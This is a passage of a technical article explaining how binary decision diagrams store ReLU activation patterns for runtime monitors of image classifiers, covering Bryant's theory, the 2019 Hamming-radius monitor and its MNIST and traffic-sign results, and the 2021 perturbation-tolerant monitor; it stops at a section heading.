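# Binary decision diagrams for storing neural network activation patterns in monitoring and verification

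## Activation patterns and binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a set of bit strings. Circuit designers have relied on BDDs since the 1980s because a small graph can represent an enormous set, and a program can search, enlarge, complement or count that set without listing its members. More recently, researchers have applied BDDs to neural networks. Each neuron outputs a number when the network processes an input, and a bit string can record the approximate value of each output. In the simplest version, each bit records whether one neuron was on or off. A set of these strings, gathered over many inputs, describes the network's internal states under familiar conditions.

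Researchers use these sets for monitoring and verification. A monitor runs beside the network in operation and warns when the network's internal state falls outside the stored set. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed this in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* for camera perception in automated driving, where a network may label a scooter as a car. Verification establishes facts about every input in some range. Here researchers usually study binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are mostly +1 or −1, so that bits describe them exactly. Both uses depend on how a network yields bit strings and on which operations a decision diagram can perform on them efficiently.

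### Layers, ReLU and activation patterns

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One of the most common choices is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets all others to zero. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector.

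A single threshold turns that vector into bits. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) assigns 1 to an activation above a chosen value α and 0 otherwise. With ReLU, the natural choice is α = 0, since the function outputs either zero or a positive value. The resulting string of bits is the activation pattern. Some monitors divide the range more finely and use several bits per neuron. Theorists usually record every hidden neuron, whereas a monitor typically records one layer close to the output.

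A small example network has two inputs, x and y, and three ReLU neurons, which receive x, y and 1 − x − y. The first neuron (bit b1) is on where x > 0, the second (b2) where y > 0 and the third (b3) where x + y < 1. The three boundaries are straight lines that enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Pattern b1b2b3 | Where the inputs lie | Sample input (x, y) | Activation vector |
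|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | inside the triangle | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| 110 | beyond its sloping side | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 101 | below its bottom side | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0, 1.5) |
| 011 | left of its upright side | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 1.5) |
| 100 | in the wedge at the corner (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| 010 | in the wedge at the corner (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3, 0) |
| 001 | in the wedge at the corner (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 3) |

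The eighth string, 000, never occurs. It would need x and y both at most 0 and yet x + y at least 1.

### Cells and activation regions

The table mixes cells and activation regions, which are easy to confuse. A cell is the set of all activation vectors that share a pattern, while an activation region is the set of all inputs that produce that pattern. For the pattern 100, the cell is the ray of vectors (v, 0, 0) with v > 0 in three-dimensional space, and the activation region is a wedge in the input plane.

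An activation region can contain many inputs that produce the same vector in its cell. For example, the inputs (3, −1) and (3, −2) both produce (3, 0, 0). A cell also usually contains vectors that no input can produce. The vector (5, 5, 5) belongs to the cell of 111, but whenever all three neurons are on, their activations sum to x + y + (1 − x − y) = 1. In the extreme case of 000, the cell contains the vector (0, 0, 0), but the activation region is empty. A monitor uses only activation vectors, so it works with cells. Any claim about inputs requires using the weights to determine the corresponding regions.

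Definitions of a region differ slightly in how they treat boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define regions by strict inequalities, which excludes the boundaries. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count a neuron as off when its sum is exactly zero, which agrees with the threshold rule above and makes the regions cover the whole input space without overlap. Some of these regions can be very thin. For example, two neurons that receive y and −y are both off only on the line y = 0. Under either definition, each region is convex, and the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) inside it, because neurons that are off contribute nothing and the others output their sums unchanged.

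The number of strings a single layer can produce depends on its number of neurons, m, and its number of inputs, n. Each neuron switches along one hyperplane, and if the hyperplanes are in general position, Hanin and Rolnick give the number of regions, and so of strings, as C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n), where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the table. Forty neurons on two inputs would give 821 regions, compared with about 1.1 trillion possible strings of forty bits. The count is this low because there are few inputs. When m is no larger than n, the formula gives all 2^m strings, so a first layer of forty neurons on an image with hundreds of pixels may be able to produce every string, at least if the pixel values can range freely.

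In deeper networks, a neuron's boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Typical networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST handwritten digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training.

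Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a given network's activation regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking whether one given string can occur is easy by comparison. The string fixes which neurons are on, so the question reduces to a system of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine whether any input satisfies them. For a network of useful size, one should therefore not expect a complete list of the patterns that can occur, but one can collect the patterns that a particular dataset produces.

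### From a decision tree to a diagram

A set of n-bit strings is equivalent to a Boolean function of n bits that returns 1 for strings in the set and 0 for all others. For the three-neuron network, the function is "b1 or b2 or b3", since 000 is the only string not in the set.

A full decision tree represents such a function directly. For three bits, the root tests b1, the two nodes below it test b2, the four below those test b3, and eight leaves hold the function's values. That makes seven decision nodes. A tree for n bits has 2^n − 1, so it quickly becomes too large to store. A BDD also tests bits along a path, but it lets paths join. Lee (1959) and Akers (1978) introduced such diagrams. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), Bryant added the restriction that every path must test the bits in the same order, and showed that this makes computation much easier.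 Today "BDD" usually means the reduced form of this ordered version. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition, under which a BDD has one terminal labelled 0 and one labelled 1, no decision node has both arcs leading to the same node, and no two decision nodes test the same bit and have the same pair of successors.

In *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, Bryant (1992) gives three rules that turn any ordered tree into such a diagram: merge equal terminals, merge equal decision nodes, and delete tests that make no difference. The rules apply to the three-neuron tree as follows.

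1. The eight leaves become two terminals, 0 and 1.
2. Of the four nodes that test b3, the one reached after 00 leads to 0 or to 1 depending on the bit. Those reached after 01, 10 and 11 lead to 1 either way. These three are equal, so they merge into one.
3. The merged node tests b3 to no effect. Delete it and redirect its incoming arcs to terminal 1.
4. The node that tests b2 after b1 = 1 now has both arcs at terminal 1. It was a meaningful-looking test a moment ago, and the previous deletion has exposed it as redundant. Delete it too.

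Three decision nodes remain, in a chain. At each node, a 1 leads to terminal 1. A 0 leads to the node for the next bit, except at b3, where it leads to terminal 0.

Programs build large diagrams by combining small ones and keeping the result reduced as they go, because the full decision tree would be too big to start from. Brace, Rudell and Bryant described a software package that uses a hash table to keep diagrams reduced. Before creating a node, the package checks the table for a node with the same bit and the same successors, and reuses it if one exists.

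### Why the result is unique

For a fixed variable order, each set has exactly one reduced diagram, and every other ordered diagram of the same set is larger. Bryant proved this in 1986 by induction on the number of bits the function depends on.

If the function depends on no bits, the set is either empty or contains every string, and the diagram must be a single terminal, since any decision node above identical terminals would be redundant. If it depends on some bits, let bi be the earliest of them in the order. Setting bi to 0 and to 1 gives two simpler functions, each of which has a unique reduced diagram by the induction hypothesis. The root must test bi. The function does not depend on any earlier bit, so both arcs from a test of one would lead to equal diagrams, and the reduction rules would have removed the test. The root's two arcs must then lead to the two unique diagrams, with any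 common parts merged, so the whole diagram is unique.

The same set of patterns always produces the same diagram, regardless of the order in which the patterns are added. A program can therefore test whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams, and whether a set is empty by checking that its diagram consists only of the terminal 0.

A closely related lemma, paraphrased here from Sieling's *On the Existence of Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes for OBDD Minimization*, explains the diagram's size. Each way of fixing the bits before bi leaves a function of the remaining bits, and the reduced diagram has one node testing bi for each distinct function that still depends on bi. In terms of patterns, two beginnings can share a node exactly when the same endings complete them. In the three-neuron set, any ending completes 01, 10 or 11, but only the ending 1 completes 00, so a single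 node for b3 is enough.

The size of a diagram therefore has little to do with how many strings it holds. If the seven patterns of the example are added one at a time, in the order 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, the diagram has 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 and 3 decision nodes after each step. After the fourth step, the set contains exactly the strings with b1 = 1, so the diagram needs only one node. By contrast, the set of just 111 and 001 needs four nodes, because the diagram must check whether b1 and b2 agree. Adding the impossible string 000 to the full seven would remove every decision node and leave only the terminal 1.

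### Operations and their costs

The later systems in this field are built from a few operations. The complexities below come from Bryant's 1986 paper and his 1992 survey, and assume the hash tables that modern packages use. Here n is the number of bits in a string and m is the number of nodes in a diagram (m1 and m2 when there are two diagrams).

| Operation | Result | Cost at most proportional to |
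|---|---|---|
| Membership | whether one string is in the set | n |
| Union, intersection | strings in either set, strings in both | m1 × m2 |
| Complement | strings not in the set | m |
| Existential quantification | the set with one bit freed | m² |
| Counting | the number of strings in the set | m |

In service, a monitor checks whether a pattern belongs to the stored set. It starts at the root and follows the arc that matches each tested bit until it reaches a terminal. This takes at most one test per bit, regardless of how many patterns the set holds, and often fewer. In the example, any string that starts with 1 needs only one test.

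Swapping the labels of a binary decision diagram's two terminals gives the complement of its function without changing the diagram's size. By contrast, Bryant points out that a function written as a list of alternative conditions can be short while its complement, written the same way, is exponentially long.

Union and intersection share one procedure. It walks down both diagrams at once. When both current nodes test the same bit, it creates a node for that bit and repeats itself on the pair of 0-successors and on the pair of 1-successors. When one diagram skips a bit that the other tests, it waits in the first and moves down in the second. At the terminals it combines the two labels, with "or" for union and "and" for intersection. Written as an equation for a bit b, with f0 and f1 for the function f after setting b to 0 or 1, this is

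f or g = (not b and (f0 or g0)) or (b and (f1 or g1)).

Without a record of earlier results, the number of steps would double with every bit. The procedure therefore keeps a table of the pairs of nodes it has already processed and checks the table before processing each pair. There are at most m1 × m2 pairs, and each adds at most one node to the result, so the product of the two diagrams' sizes limits both the running time and the size of the new diagram.

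Existential quantification frees one bit, so the new set accepts a string if the old one accepted it with either value of that bit. The result is the union of two copies of the diagram, one with the bit set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. Freeing b3 in the set {001} gives {000, 001}. By repeating this over all bits, a monitor can admit patterns within a given Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two strings differ) of those it has seen. The operation doesn't take the network into account, so it can add patterns that no input can trigger, such as 000 when b3 is freed in the full three-neuron set.

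The patterns in a diagram can be counted from the bottom up. Terminal 0 has the value 0 and terminal 1 has the value 1. The value of a decision node is the sum of its two successors' values, each doubled once for every bit that the arc skips. The root's value is also doubled once for every bit before it. In the example, the node for b3 gets 0 + 1 = 1. The node for b2 gets 1 + 2 = 3, because its arc to terminal 1 skips b3. The node for b1 gets 3 + 4 = 7, which is the number of patterns. The formula in the original 1986 printing doubled each arc once too often, as Adnan Darwiche noticed in 2001. For this example it gives 24, although there are only eight possible strings. Bryant added the correction to the updated text.

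Counting the patterns in a diagram takes little computation once the diagram exists. This is consistent with the hardness of counting activation regions, because it is hard to build a diagram that contains every pattern a network can produce.

Recording observed patterns carries little risk of producing an unmanageably large diagram. Adding a pattern of n bits changes what remains to be checked only after the pattern's own prefixes, one per bit, so by the lemma about sizes it adds at most n decision nodes. A diagram of N recorded patterns therefore never exceeds N × n decision nodes, and sharing usually keeps it below that. Taking the union of two large sets can increase the size much more. Bryant constructs pairs of functions whose union, under an awkward variable order, has a diagram half as large as the product of their sizes. In one case, two diagrams of 2,048 vertices each, including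 terminals, combine into one of 2,097,152. Although the size of each result is bounded, a long series of operations can still exhaust the memory because the output of one is the input of the next. Bryant's survey counts it as an advantage that the deterioration is at least gradual, since no single operation on diagrams of moderate size can produce an exponentially large one.

### Variable order

The order of the bits, taken as given so far, can change the size of the diagram even for a three-bit function. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), which concerns collision avoidance for drones, illustrates this with "(x and y) or (y and z)". Testing x, then y, then z takes four decision nodes. Testing y first takes three, because the function is 0 whenever y is 0.

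One node hardly matters, but the gap can grow without limit. Take 2n neurons in n pairs, with bits a1, …, an and b1, …, bn, and consider the set of patterns in which at least one pair is on together:

(a1 and b1) or (a2 and b2) or … or (an and bn).

Bryant compares two bit orders for the same set. With n pairs of bits, placing the members of each pair next to each other (a1, b1, a2, b2 and so on) gives a diagram with 2n decision nodes, one per bit. Placing all the a's before all the b's gives 2(2^n − 1) nodes. The two orders therefore need 6 and 14 nodes for three pairs, and 40 and 2,097,150 for twenty.

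The order matters because it determines how much of the string a reader has to remember partway through. With adjacent pairs, the reader only needs to remember whether the last a was on, since a pair with both neurons on settles the result and any other completed pair no longer matters. With all the a's first, each of their 2^n combinations leaves a different condition to check, namely whether any partner of a neuron that was on is also on. Different conditions need different nodes, so the first n levels form a complete binary tree with 2^n − 1 nodes, and the levels for the b's add another 2^n − 1.

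If membership in a set depends only on how many bits are 1, as in the three-neuron set, every variable order gives a diagram of the same size, and that size grows at most with the square of n. Some functions have large diagrams under every order, and Bryant's example is the middle output bits of integer multiplication.

Finding the best variable order is hard. Bollig and Wegener (1996), in *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order brings a given diagram within a given number of nodes. Sieling (1998), in *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a diagram within any constant factor of the smallest one.

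In practice, people choose an order with heuristics such as local search, and many packages can reorder the bits while a computation is running. Reordering takes time, though Sieling notes that Bryant later reported it is sometimes the only way to finish within the available memory. A poor order increases memory use and construction time, but it never makes an answer wrong and barely affects the speed of membership tests, which need at most n steps under any order. Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tutorial therefore places reordering before a monitor goes into service, when the set of patterns is complete and there is still time to shrink the diagram.

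## The 2019 monitor: one bit per neuron

Cheng and colleagues presented their monitor at the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference in 2019. It works with networks that classify images. Such a network always outputs one of its classes, even for an image unlike anything in its training data. To build the monitor, a program runs the training images through the trained network once more and stores the activation patterns of one layer, without changing the network.

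### Recording patterns class by class

The monitor has a separate set of patterns for each class. A training image adds its pattern to the set for "stop sign" only if its label is "stop sign" and the network also classifies it as one. In operation, the network classifies an image, and the monitor then looks up the image's pattern only in the set for that class. If the network classifies a scooter as a car, the monitor checks the set for cars, even if the pattern is in the set for scooters.

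Cheng and colleagues monitor a layer close to the output, because neurons there tend to respond to high-level features of an image. They interpret each bit as showing whether a feature is present or absent. The monitored neurons must use ReLU, but the rest of the network can be any size and use other activation functions.

The sets leave out training images that the network misclassifies, since their patterns would make similar mistakes look familiar to the monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this choice on a different monitor, which stores a range of values for each neuron. Across 54 combinations of datasets and networks, leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the average share of warnings that were correct stayed at 68%. The rule can have little effect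 on a network that fits its training data well, because it excludes few images. The digit classifier of Cheng and colleagues reached 99.34% training accuracy, so the rule excluded only about 400 of 60,000 images.

### Enlarging the set

A new image of a familiar kind often produces a pattern that differs in a few bits from every recorded one. In the traffic-sign experiment below, about a third of the test images had a pattern not in the recorded set. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance γ (the radius) of a recorded one.

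For a single class, let Z(0) be the set of recorded patterns. Cheng and colleagues define the larger sets recursively:

Z(γ) = Z(γ − 1) ∪ {p : some pattern in Z(γ − 1) differs from p in exactly one bit}.

The second step adds patterns that differ from a recorded one in two bits, because flipping one of those bits gives a pattern that the first step added. In general, Z(γ) contains exactly the patterns within distance γ of a recorded pattern. Cheng and colleagues call this set the "comfort zone" of the class.

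Existential quantification carries out each step without listing any patterns. Their example starts from Z(0) = {001}. In the results, a dash stands for a bit that may take either value:

| Bit freed | Result | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| first | -01 | 001, 101 |
| second | 0-1 | 001, 011 |
| third | 00- | 001, 000 |

The union of the three results is Z(1) = {001, 101, 011, 000}. Repeating the step on these four patterns adds 111, 100 and 010, which gives Z(2). Only 110 is outside Z(2), because it differs from 001 in all three bits.

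The full algorithm has fifteen lines:

- Lines 1 to 3 create an empty diagram for every class.
- Lines 4 to 8 loop over the training images. If the network classifies an image correctly, line 6 converts its pattern into a diagram and adds it to the diagram of its class by union.
- Line 9 creates an empty diagram for every class and every radius from 1 to γ.
- Lines 10 to 14 fill these diagrams, starting with radius 1. For each neuron j, line 12 frees bit j in the diagram for the previous radius and adds the result to the diagram for the current radius.
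- Line 15 returns one diagram per class, the one for radius γ.

Line 12 has to read the finished diagram for the previous radius, not the one under construction. Otherwise each newly freed bit would combine with all the bits freed before it, and a single pass over the neurons would produce the set of all possible strings, so the monitor would never raise a warning. With 40 neurons and radius 2, the enlargement takes 80 quantifications and 80 unions per class, regardless of the number of training images.

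### Why the enlarged set can stay small

Around a single pattern of 40 bits, radius 2 covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns: the pattern itself, those that differ in one bit and those that differ in two. The diagram for this set needs only 114 decision nodes, because the result of the remaining tests depends only on how many of the bits already tested differ from the recorded pattern. That number is 0, 1 or 2, since a third difference leads straight to terminal 0. Each bit therefore needs at most three nodes, and those near the two ends need fewer.

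For n neurons and radius r below n, the same reasoning gives (r + 1)(n − r) nodes. The formula gives 4 nodes for the set Z(1) in the example above. The set of all patterns within radius 10 of one 40-bit pattern has about 1.2 billion members, and its diagram has 330 nodes.

This calculation covers one recorded pattern, but a class has many. With many, the diagram has to distinguish the beginnings of strings by their distance from every recorded pattern that could still match, so the three-node argument no longer holds. Each stored string still adds at most one node per bit, which gives a general upper bound. For 6,000 different recorded patterns, roughly the number of training images per digit, that bound is 6,000 × 821 × 40, or about 197 million nodes. The real diagram should be much smaller, because recorded patterns of one class resemble each other and their neighbourhoods overlap. How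 much smaller would have to be measured, and Cheng and colleagues report no diagram sizes, construction times or memory use.

In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling rebuilt the monitor to compare it with their own, which stores ranges of values. The rebuilt monitor worked on a last hidden layer of 40 neurons, but constructing it for a layer of 84 used up 8 GB of memory, although Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables. For the 40 neurons, construction from 60,000 training images took 48 seconds and checking 10,000 test images took 17 seconds. Their own monitor took 8 and 2 seconds on four layers.

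The slow checking is surprising because a lookup in a finished decision diagram requires at most 40 tests, at any radius. Henzinger and colleagues explain that a lookup requires deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable, which takes a lot of computation, but their 17 seconds may be due more to their implementation than to decision diagrams. The memory failure is harder to attribute to the implementation, since theory gives no useful bound for construction.

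### Choosing which neurons to monitor

For large layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the network's output for a given class c. They measure a neuron's effect by the derivative ∂s/∂a, where s is the output for c and a is the neuron's activation, and keep the neurons for which its absolute value is large. If the monitored layer comes directly before the output layer and the output layer applies no nonlinear function, the derivative is the weight connecting the neuron to the output for c, so neurons can be selected by sorting these weights by absolute value.

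The monitor accepts any value of a neuron it leaves out, so leaving out neurons enlarges the accepted set, as increasing the radius does. When the monitor covers 21 of a layer's 84 neurons, each stored 21-bit pattern matches 2^63 patterns of the whole layer.

A radius of 2 allows any two monitored bits to change, while selection allows unlimited changes in neurons with little influence on the chosen class. Selection can therefore make unfamiliar objects harder to detect. For example, a neuron that responds to scooters may have almost no weight in the score for "car", so a monitor for "car" would leave it out, even though its activity would be good evidence that the image shows something else.

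### Two experiments on image benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks. The first classified MNIST handwritten digits with 98.81% validation accuracy, and they monitored all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer. The second classified the 43 kinds of sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with 96.73% validation accuracy. For this network, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and used the gradient method to select which quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer to monitor.

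They then increased the radius step by step and recorded how often the monitor issued a warning and how often the network's answer was wrong in those cases.

| Network | Radius γ | Images with a warning | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
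| GTSRB, stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

All these images come from the conditions the networks were built for, so in that sense every warning is a false positive, and the third column gives the false-positive rate. The fourth column gives the share of warnings that were still useful because the network had made a mistake. Cheng and colleagues propose increasing the radius until warnings usually coincide with mistakes. They consider radius 0 too strict for the traffic signs because the monitor warned on a third of the images, while the network was wrong on about 3%.

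The table omits the share of all mistakes that the monitor caught, but the MNIST percentages are precise enough to calculate it. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate of 1.19% means 119 mistakes. The calculated counts below do not appear in the paper.

| Radius γ | Warnings | On wrong answers | On correct answers | Share of the 119 mistakes caught | Error rate without a warning |
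|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% | 1.01% |

As the radius grows from 0 to 2, the share of warnings that point to a mistake rises from 10.7% to 31.7%, while the share of mistakes caught falls from 69% to 16%. At radius 2, the monitor gives no warning for 100 of the 119 mistakes, and 1.01% of the answers without a warning are wrong, compared with 1.19% of all the network's answers. According to the paper's abstract, the monitors can flag a significant portion of the misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. On MNIST, the monitor catches the largest portion at radius 0 but has the smallest false-positive rate at radius 2.

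The same counts support the underlying idea, because this network's error rate rises with Hamming distance from the recorded patterns. Subtracting each row from the one above gives the error rate at each distance. The network got 0.4% wrong of the 9,234 images whose pattern was in the recorded set. At distance 1 it got 38 of 565 wrong (6.7%), at distance 2 it got 25 of 141 wrong (18%), and beyond that 19 of 60 (32%). A monitor with a fixed radius discards much of this information by reducing the distance to a yes or a no. For example, raising the radius from 1 to 2 stops the monitor from flagging the images at distance 2, on which the network is wrong about fifteen times as often as it is overall.

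The stop-sign results rest on much less data. At radius 0, the monitor warned on 32.92% of the images, and 10.13% of those warnings were on mistakes, so 3.33% of the images had both a warning and a wrong answer. The network was wrong on only 3.27% of the whole validation set, so the percentages cannot refer to that set. The smallest sample that fits all eight percentages is 240 images, assuming that Cheng and colleagues truncated some percentages instead of rounding them. With 240 images, the monitor would have warned on 79, 36, 17 and 11 images at radii 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 8, 7, 7 and 6 of those warnings would have been on mistakes, which makes the 54.54% reported at radius 3 a matter of 6 warnings out of 11.

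On these numbers, enlargement worked better than on MNIST, since it removed 68 warnings, only two of which were for mistakes. But 11 warnings are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the images were independent, a 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 11 would run from about 23% to 83%, and they probably aren't independent. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, took exactly 30 images of each physical sign as a car drove past it. If the sample consists of images of stop signs, its 240 images show only eight signs. All six mistakes at radius 3 could come from a single badly lit sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, explain that they kept all images of a sign in the same subset because splitting them would have made the subsets statistically dependent.

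In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues did not check whether the network's own confidence score would have identified the same mistakes. They also did not test the networks on unfamiliar objects, although their opening example is a scooter that a network classifies as a car. They describe a trial on a system that selects the car in front during automated highway driving, but give no results for it.

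### What a warning guarantees

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" for their monitor, in contrast to the probabilistic assurances of statistical methods. They write that if the monitor reports an unseen pattern, "the occurrence is always genuine".

The construction guarantees that a pattern outside the stored set differs in more than γ monitored bits from the pattern of every correctly classified training image of that class. This holds for any input, including inputs from conditions that nobody anticipated. The algorithm only adds to the recorded patterns, so the stored set contains them all and the monitor never warns on a training image that the network classified correctly.

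The network's answer can be correct even when the monitor issues a warning. In the reconstruction, it was correct for 41 of the 60 warnings on MNIST at radius 2. A warning also does not prove that the image is new, because a training image that the network misclassified can trigger one.

When the monitor gives no warning, the pattern is within the chosen radius of a recorded one, but the network's answer may still be wrong. One reason is that each bit records only whether a neuron is on, while the answer also depends on how strongly it is activated. Suppose the scores for "car" and "scooter" equal the activations of two neurons. The activation vectors (5, 1) and (1, 5) then lead to different answers but share the pattern 11. If the training data include clear examples of both classes, the recorded sets for both classes contain 11. A scooter that produces (5, 1) will then be classified as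 a car without a warning. Enlarging the sets also adds patterns on which nobody has observed the network.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the guarantee makes certification easier because real driving will differ from any test set, which undermines probabilistic claims. The guarantee itself does hold despite such differences, but it covers only activation patterns. A safety engineer mainly wants to know how often the network is wrong with and without a warning, and those figures are statistical. In a footnote, they acknowledge that applying the 31.66% to operation assumes that the mix of images does not change, which is the assumption the guarantee was supposed to avoid.

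Guérin and colleagues' results suggest that a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not remove this problem. They simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from outside the training conditions and accepted every image from inside. When the outside images showed entirely new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in most experiments, because networks also make mistakes on familiar kinds of input. It missed more when the outside images were altered versions of familiar ones. They recommend evaluating monitors by the mistakes they catch. Cheng and colleagues had already reported results about mistakes, but not the share that the monitor caught.

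### Later use

The monitor soon became part of *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), open-source software for building a safety argument about a neural network, from data collection to operation. The monitor supplies the evidence for the operating phase, when no correct labels are available to check against. It is one of ten kinds of evidence in the scheme, alongside test coverage measures and formal verification, and does not certify a network by itself. The code repository includes worked examples of the monitor for MNIST and GTSRB.

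*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020) describes work with two companies, one detecting diabetic eye disease in medical images and the other detecting incidents in road tunnels. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) list the 2019 monitor first in a chronological table of sixteen methods in their survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, and conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

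Other researchers stored activation patterns without using decision diagrams. One team stored them as plain arrays on graphics processors, and in a 2023 tutorial Cheng and colleagues credit that team with state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) uses decision diagrams in a monitor that doesn't rely on activation patterns, to search a growing record of past inputs for close matches.

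*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, by Cheng, who was by then at DENSO, is the most direct successor to the 2019 monitor. Small changes to an input can push an activation across its threshold and flip a bit, and the resulting false positives had hindered practical use. To address this, Cheng calculated how far such changes can move each neuron while building the monitor, and also allowed more than one bit per neuron.

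## The 2021 monitor: several bits per neuron and tolerance to perturbation

Cheng designed the 2021 monitor after earlier activation monitors gave too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. Those monitors had done well on tidy benchmarks such as MNIST. Cheng gives 1% of images as an example of a false-positive rate that is unacceptable in automated driving.

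The trouble arises because the training images are a finite sample, which was enough to train the network but did not show every pattern that ordinary conditions produce. Even the slight changes in light over a day are enough to flip bits whose activations lie near a threshold. Adding validation images to the stored set did not help enough. The Hamming enlargement of the 2019 monitor is imprecise because it lets any bit flip, including bits that no small change in the image could flip. Cheng instead calculates which bits a small change to each training image might flip, and lets only those bits vary.

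### Bounds in place of activations

The calculation has two settings, the perturbation size Δ and the layer at which the perturbation occurs. Each output of that layer, or each pixel if the layer is the input, may change by up to Δ independently of the others. For each monitored neuron, the program needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u that hold under all these changes.

Cheng obtains the bounds by interval bound propagation, which carries a range for every neuron from layer to layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write each range as a centre and a radius. A layer with weights W and biases b turns centres c and radii r into

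new centres = Wc + b, new radii = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then applies to both ends of each range. This costs roughly as much as two ordinary passes through the network per training image, and only during construction. In operation, the monitor computes an ordinary activation pattern and looks it up, as in 2019.

A small example network has inputs x and y, two neurons p = ReLU(x + y) and q = ReLU(x − y), and one monitored neuron m = ReLU(p − 2q − 0.5). The training input is (2, 1), and Δ = 0.1 at the input.

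| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| y | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| p | 3 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| q | 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| p − 2q − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| m, after ReLU | | | 0 to 1.1 |

Without perturbation, m is 0.5. With it, the monitor has to reckon with anything from l = 0 to u = 1.1.

### One bit: on, off or either

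For a neuron with threshold c, the bit is now 1 if l > c and 0 if u ≤ c. If the range crosses the threshold, the bit is written as a dash, and the monitor accepts both values. With c = 0, neuron m gets a dash. If Δ were 0.05, its range would be 0.2 to 0.8, and its bit would be 1.

A pattern with dashes stands for several ordinary patterns. Cheng's example is (1, –, –, 0), which stands for 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. Written out, the number of patterns doubles with every dash, but a binary decision diagram doesn't need to write them out. The four patterns are exactly those that satisfy

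b1 and not b4,

so the diagram tests b1 and b4 and skips the two bits in between. (Cheng's footnote gives the free bits as b3 and b4, evidently a slip for b2 and b3.) Dashes even make the diagram of a single training image smaller. If 10 of 40 bits are free, the image contributes 1,024 patterns, and its diagram is a chain of 30 decision nodes, ten fewer than for one fully specified pattern.

Cheng is right that translating dashes causes no exponential growth for a single image, but the union over many images can still grow exponentially under a bad variable order. Twenty fully specified patterns of 40 bits never need more than 800 decision nodes, because each image adds at most one node per bit. Free bits remove that guarantee and make the variable order matter more. Suppose that each of twenty images fixes a different pair of neurons as on and leaves the other 38 bits free. Their union is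 the earlier example "at least one pair is on together", which needs 40 nodes under a good variable order and about two million under a bad one. A real network is unlikely to produce such an extreme set, but the paper gives no diagram sizes.

Work on verification also uses patterns that leave some neurons unconstrained. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) defines a pattern as one set of neurons that must be on and another that must be off, while the rest can be either.

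### Two bits: four intervals

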